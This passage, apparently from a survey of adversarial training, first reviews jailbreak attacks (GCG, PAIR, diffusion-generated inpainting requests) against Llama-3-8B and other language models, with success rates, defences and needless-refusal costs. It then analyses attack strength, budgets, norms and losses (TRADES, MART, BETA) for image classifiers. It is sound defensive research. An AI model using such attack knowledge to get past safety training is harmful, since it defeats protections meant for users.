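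They tested Llama-3-8B on 100 harmful behaviours with five attacks. These were GCG, PAIR, repeated sampling with the plain request, random variations of the request, and "inpainting", which generates requests with a diffusion model. The last column gives the share of harmless requests the model answered in XSTest, a test for needless refusals.

| Training | GCG success | PAIR success | Inpainting success | Broken by at least one attack | Harmless requests answered |
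|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 30% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

DAT's advantage comes entirely from inpainting, the same technique that produced its training requests. On the other attacks, it is no better overall than CAT or MixAT. The test behaviours came from a different dataset, so DAT did not simply memorise them, but the comparison is still biased in its favour. None of the five attacks translates requests or puts them in the past tense, though models' failures on such requests motivated the work.

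The embedding attack is still necessary. A model trained on the generated requests without this attack resisted inpainting fairly well, but random variations of a request succeeded on 88% of behaviours.

The results also show how much measured robustness depends on which attacks are used. Zhang and colleagues tested a MixAT version of Llama-3-8B with four attacks, none of them inpainting, and found an average success rate of 3.1%. This average understates the model's vulnerability, since an attacker needs only one method that works.

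The evidence on adaptive attacks is limited. Xhonneux and colleagues tried a published adaptive attack that had succeeded on every test request against the original Phi-3-Mini, and it failed on every request against versions trained with CAT or CAPO. But they ran the attack with its published commands instead of redesigning it for their defence. With only about 40 requests, zero successes is consistent with a true success rate of up to 7%.

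In a separate check, an embedding attack with no limit on ε broke all their models. This is a good sign for the evaluation, because gradient masking could have made such an attack fail. It also means the training offers little protection against attackers who have the weights and can alter the embeddings.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Adversarially trained models can learn to refuse a style of writing instead of harmful content. The harmful requests in the training data are mostly blunt commands. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but would explain how to build a bomb if asked politely. R2D2 answered 42.5% of 40 harmless commands. Phi-3-Mini answered 97.5% before adversarial training, 65% after CAT and 90% after CAPO.

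Knowledge tests can miss this damage because they often omit the formatting used in chats. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the R2D2 model scored slightly higher than Zephyr-7B, a comparable model without adversarial training. When Xhonneux and colleagues added the chat formatting, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 questions. Zephyr refused none before CAT and 217 after.

The quality of open-ended answers can fall even further. Fu and Wang measured how often each model's answers beat a fixed reference model's, adjusting for length. After CAT, the win rate fell from 91.1% to 77.1% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 91.0% to 15.8% for Mistral-7B. GCG still succeeded in 20.6% of attempts against Qwen2.5-7B and 7.4% against Mistral-7B, so Mistral-7B was more robust but lost more usefulness.

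Zhang and colleagues tried to improve this trade-off with WARDEN, a method that gives more weight to the prompts that the model handles worst. Each prompt's weight is proportional to e^(L/τ), where L is its safety loss and a smaller τ makes the weights differ more. For two prompts with losses of 1 and 3, the harder one receives 88% of the weight when τ is 1 but only 55% when τ is 10. WARDEN adjusts τ during training.

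On Llama-3-8B, four attacks had an average success rate of 6.25% under CAT. One version of WARDEN reduced this to zero, but the model then answered only 65% of harmless requests. Another version reduced it to 4.5% and was about as useful as CAT.

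## How does the attack used in training shape the result?

The attack used in training determines which perturbations a network learns to resist. Training on a multi-step attack protects a network against other attacks within the same threat model, but often not against perturbations outside it. Weakening the attack, by taking fewer steps or stopping early, usually raises clean accuracy and lowers robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, using more than about ten steps brings little further benefit.

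### One step or several

Mądry and colleagues trained two residual networks on CIFAR-10, one with layers ten times as wide as the other. They trained each network on unaltered images, on FGSM examples and on PGD-7 examples, with a budget of 8/255.

| Network | Training attack | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | None | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Narrow | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
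| Narrow | PGD-7 | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide | None | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD-7 | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

Both FGSM-trained networks classified FGSM examples more accurately than clean images but had no robustness to PGD, the usual sign of catastrophic overfitting. Training with PGD, a stronger attack, lowered clean accuracy by 13.3 points in the narrow network but only 7.9 in the wide one.

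A very small network may learn nothing from PGD training. Mądry and colleagues trained classifiers of handwritten digits at ε = 0.3, on pixel values from 0 to 1, the smallest with two convolutional layers of two and four filters. Such small networks could learn the task through ordinary training, but under PGD training they gave every image the same label. A network that assigns each of the ten digits a probability of 10% has a loss of ln 10, or 2.30, whatever the attacker does. If a small network can't get its average loss on attacked images below that, ignoring the image gives the lowest loss. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls PGD training useless for low-capacity models.

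### Where extra steps stop paying

In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, varying the number of attack steps from 1 to 16. They measured robust accuracy with a combination of strong attacks, including two from AutoAttack. The table gives step sizes in brightness levels out of 255. The computation column uses the earlier estimate of 2 units per attack step and 3 per weight update.

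| Steps | Step size | Steps × step size | Units per image | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 70.31% | 33.48% |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 7 | 87.84% | 47.75% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 10 | 11 | 87.98% | 47.91% |
| 8 | 1.8 | 14 | 19 | 86.32% | 50.05% |
| 10 | 1.8 | 18 | 23 | 84.85% | 50.80% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 29 | 35 | 85.90% | 51.31% |

Training with two attack steps gave 94% of the robust accuracy of training with ten, using about 30% of the computation. Going from ten steps to sixteen took about 50% more computation and added only 0.51 points. The ten-step result varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, so the gain is small but probably real. The gain was almost the same (0.46 points) with 500,000 extra training images. Weight averaging, which needs almost no computation, improved the same network by 1.41 points.

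Doubling the steps from two to four added almost nothing, while doubling them again added 2.14 points. The step size may explain this. With up to four steps, the attack could move a pixel value by at most 10 levels. Crossing the allowed range takes 16 levels, so from some random starting points the attack couldn't reach the worst perturbation. With ten steps, it could cross the whole range. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the number of steps from the distance they cover, and four longer steps might have done better.

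A less obvious setting is the network's mode during the attack. Many image classifiers contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale their inputs using averages. In training mode, these layers use the current batch's averages and also update a running record for use in testing. An attack run in this mode therefore updates the record at every step with averages from partly perturbed images. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared this with an attack that leaves the record unchanged. Across six network designs, leaving it unchanged raised clean accuracy by 0.89 to 1.91 points and changed accuracy under AutoAttack by at most 0.34 points in either direction.

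### Should the attack start weak?

Early in training, a network's decision boundaries are still nearly arbitrary, and a full-strength attack can push most images across them. The network then has to fit the worst perturbations before it has learned to recognise the objects. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, argued that thorough attacks matter late in training but are unnecessary early on and can even reduce the final robustness. They measured how thoroughly an attack had solved the inner problem with

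$$c(x^k) = \varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert_1 - \langle x^k - x^0,\; g\rangle$$

where x⁰ is the original image, xᵏ is the image after k steps and g is the gradient of the loss at xᵏ. The first term is the most that any allowed perturbation could raise the loss if the gradient were constant, and the second is the part the attack has already achieved. If g is (−2, 1, −1) and ε is 0.25, the first term is 1.0. The perturbation (−0.25, 0, 0) achieves 0.5, so c is 0.5, while (−0.25, 0.25, −0.25) achieves the full 1.0 and c is zero.

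Their training method stops attacking an image once c falls below a threshold, and lowers the threshold to zero as training proceeds. But c is also zero wherever the gradient is zero, so an attack blocked by gradient masking appears to have converged.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) used a simpler rule in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*. Their "friendly" adversarial training stops the attack soon after the network first misclassifies the image. The attack may take a set number of further steps, and this number increases during training. The rule also saves computation, since many attacks end early.

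Pang and colleagues tested this rule against PGD training with the full attack throughout. They also tested a warm-up, which raises ε from zero to 8/255 over the first epochs. The table shows a ten-epoch warm-up and the friendly schedule that did best under AutoAttack, which raises the tolerance at epochs 40 and 70.

| Network | Attack schedule | Clean accuracy | Under PGD-10 | Under AutoAttack |
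|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Full attack | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| ResNet-18 | Friendly | 86.52% | 52.65% | 46.60% |
| ResNet-18 | Warm-up | 82.64% | 53.65% | 48.44% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | Full attack | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | Friendly | 88.29% | 56.06% | 50.19% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | Warm-up | 86.66% | 56.25% | 51.88% |

Friendly training raises the ResNet-18's clean accuracy by 4 points and lowers its robust accuracy under PGD-10 by less than 1 point. Under AutoAttack, robust accuracy falls by about 2 points on both networks. The other two friendly schedules lost between 2.4 and 2.8 points. The method therefore trades robustness for clean accuracy, much as taking fewer steps does in the experiments of Gowal and colleagues.

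All six warm-up runs scored 0.03 to 0.49 points lower under AutoAttack than training with the full attack throughout, which also counts against the idea that a strong attack does damage early in training. At this budget, networks of ordinary size can evidently train against the full attack from the start. The digit classifiers that ignored their input suggest that larger budgets or smaller networks could be different.

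The model released by Zhang, Xu and colleagues does score higher, with 53.51% under AutoAttack on a WideResNet-34-10, but its training also differed in other ways, such as a weaker penalty on large weights. Pang and colleagues averaged 53.94% over five runs on the same kind of network using TRADES and a full-strength attack, so a high score doesn't require a friendly schedule.

### The perturbation budget

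The training budget can differ from the testing budget. Gowal and colleagues trained networks with three budgets and tested all of them at 8/255.

| Training budget | Clean, PGD training | Robust, PGD training | Clean, TRADES | Robust, TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 84.85% | 50.80% | 82.74% | 51.91% |
| 8.8/255 | 82.13% | 51.65% | 82.93% | 52.80% |
| 9.6/255 | 83.60% | 51.81% | 81.85% | 52.50% |

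In PGD training, raising the budget by 20% added 1.01 points of robust accuracy, about twice the gain from six extra attack steps, and needed no extra computation. The effect on clean accuracy is unclear from these runs, because clean accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 1.20 points even at a fixed budget. The pattern was more regular with the 500,000 extra images. As the budget grew, clean accuracy fell from 90.93% to 89.39%, while robust accuracy rose only from 58.41% to 58.77%.

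A larger perturbation budget helped TRADES without the extra images but lowered its robust accuracy by 0.81 points with them. Gowal and colleagues suggest that the TRADES loss function already balances clean and robust accuracy, so a larger budget helps less. Part of the gap between two methods can come from the budget, since PGD training at 9.6/255 nearly matched TRADES at 8/255.

A larger budget also makes robust overfitting worse, so robust test accuracy falls further if training continues too long. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 2, 4, 6 and 8/255 and found a much smaller decline at 2/255.

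Robustness can end abruptly just beyond the largest perturbation allowed in training. The digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained at ε = 0.3 did at least as well against smaller perturbations, but its accuracy dropped sharply soon after ε passed 0.3. They did not report such a sharp drop on CIFAR-10.

### What a network learns from one norm

The digit classifier's weights show how closely it had fitted the threat model. Its first layer had 32 filters, but Mądry and colleagues found that it used only three, each with a single non-zero weight. Each of these filters computes

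$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x - \beta) = \max(0,\; \alpha x - \beta)$$

for one pixel value x and constants α and β. The output is zero until the pixel is bright enough, so the filter acts as a threshold. Most pixels in these images are almost black or almost white. If the threshold is at 0.5, an attacker who can change each pixel by 0.3 cannot push a black pixel past it.

This defence depends on the ℓ∞ norm. Under an ℓ2 budget of 4.5, the squared changes may add up to 20.25, so the attacker can brighten 56 black pixels by 0.6 each. All of them cross the threshold, and the network receives 56 new bright pixels out of 784.

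Mądry and colleagues nevertheless reported quite good accuracy under ℓ2 attacks of this size. They also noted that the perturbations were large enough to confuse a person, which should have raised doubts about the attack. Below the threshold, the filter's output is constant, so its gradient is zero and PGD gets no signal that brightening a black pixel would help. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) identified this kind of gradient masking as a serious problem on handwritten digits.

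On CIFAR-10, the usual limits are 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 128/255 in the ℓ2 norm, and neither set of perturbations contains the other. An ℓ2 perturbation at the limit, spread evenly over all 3,072 colour values, changes each by 2.3 levels, which is within the ℓ∞ limit. Spread evenly over fewer than 256 values, it changes each by more than 8 levels, which ℓ∞ training never covers. Changing every value by 8 levels gives a perturbation about 3.5 times as long as the ℓ2 limit allows.

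Robust accuracy scores for different norms are not comparable. Gowal and colleagues trained the same large network, a WideResNet-70-16, without extra data, once for each threat model. The ℓ∞ version had 85.29% clean and 57.20% robust accuracy, and the ℓ2 version had 90.90% and 74.50%. The higher robust accuracy does not mean the ℓ2 version is more robust in general, because each network was measured against the kind of attack used to train it.

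### Training on several norms

A linear example shows why protection against one norm can leave a network vulnerable to another, and why protecting against both involves a tradeoff. Suppose each input has 101 values. In class +1, the first value is 1 and the other hundred are each 0.2. In class −1, all the signs are reversed. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every value by up to 0.25. An ℓ1 attacker can make changes whose absolute sizes add up to at most 2, and does the most damage by putting the whole change on the value with the largest weight.

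| Weight on the first value | Weight on each other value | Clean score | Score under the ℓ∞ attack | Score under the ℓ1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 20 | −5 | 18 |
| 14 | 1 | 34 | 5.5 | 6 |

A classifier that relies on the one strong value resists the ℓ∞ attack but fails under the ℓ1 attack, and one that relies on the hundred weak values does the reverse. The mixture in the last row resists both attacks but keeps only 16% to 18% of its clean score, compared with 75% and 90% for the specialised classifiers under the attacks they resist. No choice of weights keeps more than a sixth of the clean score under both attacks. With a little noise in the data, the mixture would start to make mistakes long before the specialised classifiers did.

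Tramèr and Boneh proved that such a trade-off must exist for a simple statistical model of the data. They also trained networks on several attacks at once, using either the perturbation with the highest loss for each image or the average loss over all the perturbations. None of these networks was as robust as networks trained on each attack separately. On handwritten digits, networks trained against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks classified only about 50% of images correctly under all three.

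Joint training also needs much more computation. Three separate ten-step attacks take 60 units per image, and the weight update brings the total to at least 63, which is 21 times as much as ordinary training. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, combined the three attacks into one. At each step, their attack computes one gradient, uses it to try a move suited to each norm, and keeps the move that raises the loss most. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network withstood all three kinds of attack on 47.0% of test images, compared with 40.6% for earlier methods. The budgets were 0.03 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1.

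### Attacks absent from training

Within a single threat model, PGD training also protects well against attacks not used in training. Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network kept 46.8% accuracy under a 30-step attack that used a different loss, slightly more than under PGD-20. Their digit classifier, trained on PGD-40, kept 94.0% accuracy under a 40-step attack with that loss and 89.3% under 100 PGD steps with twenty restarts.

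Testing a network on adversarial examples made on another shows how much the training attack determines which weaknesses remain. Mądry and colleagues generated PGD-7 examples on separately trained copies of the wide network, and the table gives each target network's accuracy on them.

| Target network | Examples from an ordinarily trained copy | Examples from an FGSM-trained copy | Examples from a PGD-trained copy |
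|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinarily trained | 0.0% | 51.3% | 79.7% |
| FGSM-trained | 56.5% | 0.0% | 71.6% |
| PGD-trained | 86.0% | 86.3% | 64.2% |

Each network did worst on examples from a copy trained in the same way. Examples from an ordinary copy fooled the ordinary network every time, but lowered the PGD-trained network's accuracy by only 1.3 points from its clean accuracy of 87.3%. The ordinary network kept an accuracy of 79.7% on examples from a PGD-trained copy. PGD training therefore removes the weaknesses of ordinary training but leaves different ones, which copies trained with the same attack partly share. An attacker without access to the network would do best to train a copy with the same method.

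Many harmless changes to an image exceed every norm limit discussed here. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel leaves its subject unchanged, but can change a colour value at a sharp edge by 200 levels, 25 times the usual ℓ∞ limit. Robust accuracy at 8/255 doesn't measure how a network handles such changes, and the network handles them only if another part of its training covers them, such as the random shifts commonly applied to CIFAR-10 images.

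Language models have the same problem. In tests by Hu and colleagues, training on embedding perturbations protected a model against GCG but not against requests generated by a diffusion model.

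## How does the loss function shape the result?

In adversarial training, the attack alters each image to raise a loss, and the weight update then lowers a loss on the altered image. PGD adversarial training uses cross-entropy for both steps, and researchers have proposed many replacements. On CIFAR-10, the best of them raise robust accuracy by one to two percentage points under strong attacks when the training budget is the same. The gains often look larger under weaker attacks, because some losses make a network's gradients less useful to an attack without making the network much more robust.

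The survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a general algorithm in which the attack can use a different loss, different labels and even a different network from the weight update.

### TRADES and the two kinds of error

Let p_k(x) be the probability that the network gives to class k, y the correct class and x̂ the attacked image. PGD adversarial training minimises the cross-entropy on the attacked image:

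$$L_{\mathrm{PGD}} = -\log p_y(\hat{x})$$

TRADES uses the clean image as well:

$$L_{\mathrm{TRADES}} = -\log p_y(x) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\hat{x})\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The first term rewards a correct answer on the clean image. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the network's predictions on the two images are identical and grows as they differ more. The weight β sets how much the second term counts. The attack in TRADES normally maximises the KL divergence instead of the cross-entropy.

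Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived this loss from a problem with two classes, where the label y is +1 or −1 and the sign of a score f(x) gives the answer. The robust error is the share of inputs for which some allowed perturbation leads to a wrong answer. An input can count towards it in two ways. Either the classifier is already wrong on the clean input (natural error), or it is right but the input lies within ε of the decision boundary (boundary error). No input belongs to both groups, so

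$$R_{\mathrm{robust}} = R_{\mathrm{natural}} + R_{\mathrm{boundary}}$$

A classifier with 15% natural error and 30% boundary error therefore has 55% robust accuracy.

Gradient descent cannot minimise these errors directly, because each input counts as either 0 or 1. It needs a smooth loss φ that is at least 1 whenever its argument is zero or negative, such as φ(a) = log₂(1 + e^(−a)). For a misclassified input, f(x)y is not positive, so φ(f(x)y) is at least 1. For an input near the boundary, some perturbed version x′ has a score of the opposite sign, so φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ) is at least 1 for any positive constant λ. Adding the two gives an upper bound on the robust error:

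$$R_{\mathrm{robust}} \le \mathbb{E}\left[\varphi\big(f(x)\,y\big) + \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \varphi\big(f(x)\,f(x')/\lambda\big)\right]$$

Zhang and colleagues prove a sharper version of this bound. With more than two classes, the KL divergence replaces the second φ, and β replaces 1/λ. The label appears only in the first term. A network that gives the same wrong answer to both versions of an image makes a natural error on that image but no boundary error.

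The TRADES paper also gives an example in which clean and robust accuracy conflict. The interval from 0 to 1 is split into stretches of length ε with alternating labels. A classifier that follows the labels exactly has 100% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy, because every point lies within ε of a boundary. A classifier that always answers "positive" has 50% clean accuracy and 50% robust accuracy. As β rises from zero, the best classifier under the TRADES loss changes from the first to the second.

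### MART and misclassified images

An adversarial example normally starts from an image the network classifies correctly, but during training the network gets some images wrong before any attack. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, studied how much these images affect robustness. They trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10 and collected the 13% of training images it misclassified and an equal number it classified correctly. They then retrained the network several times, treating one group differently each time, and measured robust accuracy under PGD-20.

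Wang and colleagues found that leaving misclassified images unperturbed during training drastically lowered robust accuracy, while leaving correctly classified images unperturbed had only a slight effect. Attacking the misclassified images with FGSM instead of PGD-10 made almost no difference. Adding a KL penalty to the loss on misclassified images helped considerably, and more than adding it for correctly classified ones. They concluded that, for misclassified images, the loss used to update the weights matters more than the strength of the attack.

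Their method, MART, minimises

$$L_{\mathrm{MART}} = -\log p_y(\hat{x}) - \log\Big(1 - \max_{k\neq y} p_k(\hat{x})\Big) + \lambda\,\big(1 - p_y(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\hat{x})\big)$$

The loss has three terms. The first is the usual cross-entropy, and the second penalizes the probability of the strongest wrong class. The third is the TRADES penalty multiplied by a factor that depends on the clean image. This factor is near 1 when the network gives the correct class little probability and near 0 when the network is confident and right.

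Two images from a three-class problem show how the losses differ. The first class is correct for both. For the first image, the attack changes the predicted probabilities from (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). For the second, which the network misclassifies even without an attack, it changes them from (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). With β and λ both set to 5, the losses are as follows.

| Loss | Correctly classified image | Misclassified image | Ratio |
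|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on the attacked image | 0.69 | 2.30 | 3.3 |
| TRADES | 1.21 | 1.99 | 1.6 |
| MART | 1.25 | 4.46 | 3.6 |

MART puts the most emphasis on the image that the network already misclassifies, and TRADES puts relatively little. MART's KL penalty is larger for that image (0.55, compared with 0.20), while the TRADES penalty is smaller (0.78, compared with 0.98).

### A quadratic upper bound

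You and Lee replace the cross-entropy on the attacked image with an upper bound on it. Let f(x) now be the vector of scores that the network turns into probabilities, and Δ the change in those scores caused by the attack. The cross-entropy is a smooth function of the scores, and its curvature never exceeds ½, so

$$-\log p_y(\hat{x}) \;\le\; -\log p_y(x) + \Delta^{\top}\big(p(x) - e_y\big) + \tfrac{1}{4}\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$$

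where e_y is 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The right-hand side is the new loss. Its three terms are the clean loss, a straight-line estimate of how much the attack raises it, and a penalty on any change in the scores.

Suppose an attack changes the scores in a two-class problem from (2, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). The true loss is 0.69 and the bound is 0.127 + 0.238 + 0.625 = 0.99. The bound can also penalise harmless changes. Adding 2 to both scores doesn't change the prediction but raises the bound by 2.

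You and Lee use the bound with single-step attacks and report that it makes existing methods significantly more robust, probably by smoothing the loss surface. Because the bound is pessimistic and tends to produce large gradients, they also tried a schedule that starts with the bound and gradually shifts to the ordinary adversarial loss. They say the method adds little training time, but by the earlier count of passes, training on the clean image as well raises the computation for single-step training from 5 units per image to about 8.

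### Why maximising cross-entropy can miss an error

An attack succeeds when any wrong class gets the highest score. Cross-entropy instead measures how little probability the correct class has. Suppose an image has three possible classes, the first of which is correct, and an attack can use either of two perturbations.

| Perturbation | Scores | Cross-entropy | Highest wrong score minus correct score | Answer |
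|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.6, 1.5, 1.4) | 1.00 | −0.1 | Correct |
| B | (1.8, 1.9, −2.0) | 0.75 | +0.1 | Wrong |

Perturbation A lowers the probability of the correct class by raising the probabilities of both other classes, but neither overtakes it, so the model still classifies the input correctly. Perturbation B causes a misclassification but leaves the correct class with a higher probability than A does. An attack that maximises cross-entropy therefore selects A and misses the error at B.

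With K classes, a wrong answer has a loss of at least ln 2, or 0.69, and a correct answer has a loss of at most ln K, which is 2.30 for ten classes and 5.30 for two hundred. Between those limits, the loss alone does not show whether the answer is wrong. With two classes, the limits coincide, so there is no ambiguous range.

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey et al., 2023) gives an example in which even an attack that perfectly maximizes cross-entropy fails to cause a misclassification. A linear classifier turns an input (x₁, x₂) into the scores (−x₂, −x₁, x₁). At the input (0, −1) the scores are (1, 0, 0), and the first class is correct. Within an ℓ2 budget of 0.8, the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy is (0, 0.8). It lowers the correct score to 0.2, but the other two stay at 0, so the classifier still picks the correct class. The perturbation (0.57,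 0.57) has a slightly lower loss (0.92 instead of 0.97), but it changes the scores to about (0.43, −0.57, 0.57), so the classifier wrongly picks the third class.

The same weakness also appears in tests of real networks. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, attacked trained WideResNet-28-10 models with versions of Auto-PGD that use different losses. DLR, the scale-free loss in AutoAttack, compares the correct class's score with the highest score of any wrong class. The targeted attack aims at one wrong class at a time and repeats the search for several classes. The table gives the models' robust accuracy at ε = 8/255. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

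| Dataset | Classes | Cross-entropy | DLR | Hybrid | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 70.28% | 68.23% | 67.44% | 67.29% |
| SVHN | 10 | 68.27% | 66.21% | 64.72% | 64.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 44.06% | 39.59% | 38.94% | 38.81% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 37.43% | 32.52% | 31.40% | 31.28% |

The cross-entropy attack overstated robust accuracy by 3.0 to 4.3 points on the datasets with 10 classes, 5.3 points with 100 classes and 6.2 points with 200. This fits the argument about the number of classes, although the datasets also differ in other ways.

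The hybrid attack uses cross-entropy for its first gradient and DLR for the main search. Before the main search, it takes a few steps that push the image away from the tenth most likely class. The hybrid attack comes within 0.7 points of the targeted attack on all four datasets and takes about a seventh of the time on CIFAR-10. Reversing the order of the two losses made the attack weaker. Al-Najjar and Jelasity tested only networks that were already trained, so they did not test whether the hybrid attack would be useful during training.

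### Training against the margin

Robey and colleagues propose that the attack should maximise the margin of error, the amount by which a wrong class j beats the correct one:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\max_{j\neq y}\;\big[f_j(x+\delta) - f_y(x+\delta)\big]$$

If this maximum is positive, the perturbation that reaches it is an adversarial example; if it is negative, none exists within the budget. The weight update still minimises cross-entropy, which is an upper bound on the error, so lowering it is a sound way to lower the error. Raising an upper bound does not guarantee a higher error, so cross-entropy is a poor guide for the attack. The title calls this a non-zero-sum game because the attack and the weight update no longer optimise the same quantity.

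The BETA attack runs a separate search for each wrong class and keeps the perturbation with the largest margin. In tests on nine leading CIFAR-10 models, its results were within 0.17 points of AutoAttack's, and it was about five times as fast on average.

The evidence for using BETA in training is weaker. Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested each with several PGD attacks, BETA and Auto-PGD. The table gives each network's accuracy under the single attack that lowered it most, both for the checkpoint that did best on held-out data and for the last one. The numbers after the method names are attack steps.

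| Training method | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 83.71% | 43.64% | 39.45% |
| TRADES-10 | 81.64% | 43.34% | 40.97% |
| MART-10 | 78.80% | 44.81% | 41.12% |
| BETA-5 | 87.02% | 41.44% | 41.02% |
| BETA-10 | 85.37% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA-20 | 82.11% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

With early stopping, ten-step BETA training is about as robust as the alternatives. If training continues to the end, its robust accuracy falls by only 0.2 points, compared with 4.2 for PGD training. Robey and colleagues conclude that BETA eliminates this decline, known as robust overfitting, and that the decline comes from using the wrong loss in the attack.

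The result is striking, but it comes from one kind of network on one dataset, and some of the measurements are odd. The last PGD-trained checkpoint had 39.45% accuracy under PGD-40 but 42.62% under Auto-PGD, which is normally the stronger attack. The baselines also look poorly tuned. Pang and colleagues' PGD-trained ResNet-18 had 48.51% accuracy under the full AutoAttack, higher than any network in the table had under the single attack that lowered its accuracy most.

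A two-class problem would test the explanation more sharply. With two classes, the cross-entropy is log(1 + e^M), where M is the margin, so both losses have the same worst perturbation. If the wrong attack loss causes robust overfitting, PGD training on two classes should not produce it.

BETA training also needs far more computation. On CIFAR-10, nine searches of ten steps each take 180 units per image, so an update takes about 183 units, compared with 23 for PGD-10 training and 3 for ordinary training. With a hundred classes, it would need 99 searches per image.

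### Changing one loss at a time

The closest independent evidence on margin attacks in training predates BETA. Gowal and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with every combination of two losses for the weight update and three for the attack, using early stopping in all runs. Their margin attack was simpler than BETA because it made a single search against the strongest wrong class.

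The table gives robust accuracy under a PGD-40 attack that maximises the margin, and under a much stronger combination of attacks. On two published models, the combination's results were within 0.06 points of AutoAttack's. The last column is for networks trained with 500,000 extra images.

| Loss for the weights | Loss for the attack | Clean accuracy | Under PGD-40 | Under strong attacks | Under strong attacks, extra images |
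|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy | 84.85% | 53.87% | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| Cross-entropy | KL | 88.21% | 50.67% | 48.53% | 56.89% |
| Cross-entropy | Margin | 85.12% | 54.72% | 48.79% | 55.18% |
| TRADES | Cross-entropy | 83.01% | 54.19% | 52.76% | 58.98% |
| TRADES | KL | 82.74% | 53.85% | 51.91% | 59.45% |
| TRADES | Margin | 81.60% | 54.47% | 51.28% | 57.82% |

Updating the weights with TRADES gave robust accuracy 0.6 to 3.4 points higher than updating them with cross-entropy, for every attack loss and both with and without the extra images. When the weights were updated with TRADES, attacking with cross-entropy worked best without the extra images, and attacking with the usual KL divergence worked best with them.

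Pairing a margin attack with a cross-entropy update, which Robey and colleagues later recommended, looked the most robust of the six combinations under PGD-40. Under the stronger attacks, it fell by 5.9 points and finished 2 points below ordinary PGD adversarial training. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to gradient masking. A margin loss evidently doesn't prevent the problem by itself, though running a separate search for each wrong class may. A loss that works well in a test attack can still be a poor choice for training, because the network adapts to it as it trains.

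### How a loss can create apparent robustness

MART is a more extreme case. Gowal and colleagues trained a large WideResNet-70-16 with MART and extra images, and it reached 71.08% accuracy under PGD-20 but only 60.63% under their stronger attacks.

A loss can make a test misleading by changing the scale of the scores. Very large scores can make the gradient of the cross-entropy vanish. Very small scores are also a problem, because the attack then works to raise the scores of all the wrong classes instead of focusing on the closest rival. Suppose the correct class has a score of 0.3, its closest rival 0.2 and eight other classes 0. Raising the eight others to 0.15 increases the loss from 2.06 to 2.17 but leaves the answer correct. Raising the rival to 0.4 makes the answer wrong but increases the loss only to 2.08, so a cross-entropy attack would make the first change.

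If all the scores were twenty times as large, the network would give the same answers, but the two changes would produce losses of 0.43 and 2.13. The attack would then choose the change that causes the error. With AutoAttack's DLR loss, the choice doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

Adversarial logit pairing, a 2018 method, could encourage a network to produce small scores (logits). It adds a penalty to the cross-entropy on the attacked image, proportional to the squared difference between the logits on the clean and attacked images. Dividing every logit by ten cuts this penalty by a factor of 100 without changing the network's answers. The cross-entropy term counteracts this shrinking, so the outcome depends on the penalty's weight. Gowal and colleagues list logit pairing among the defences that stronger attacks broke.

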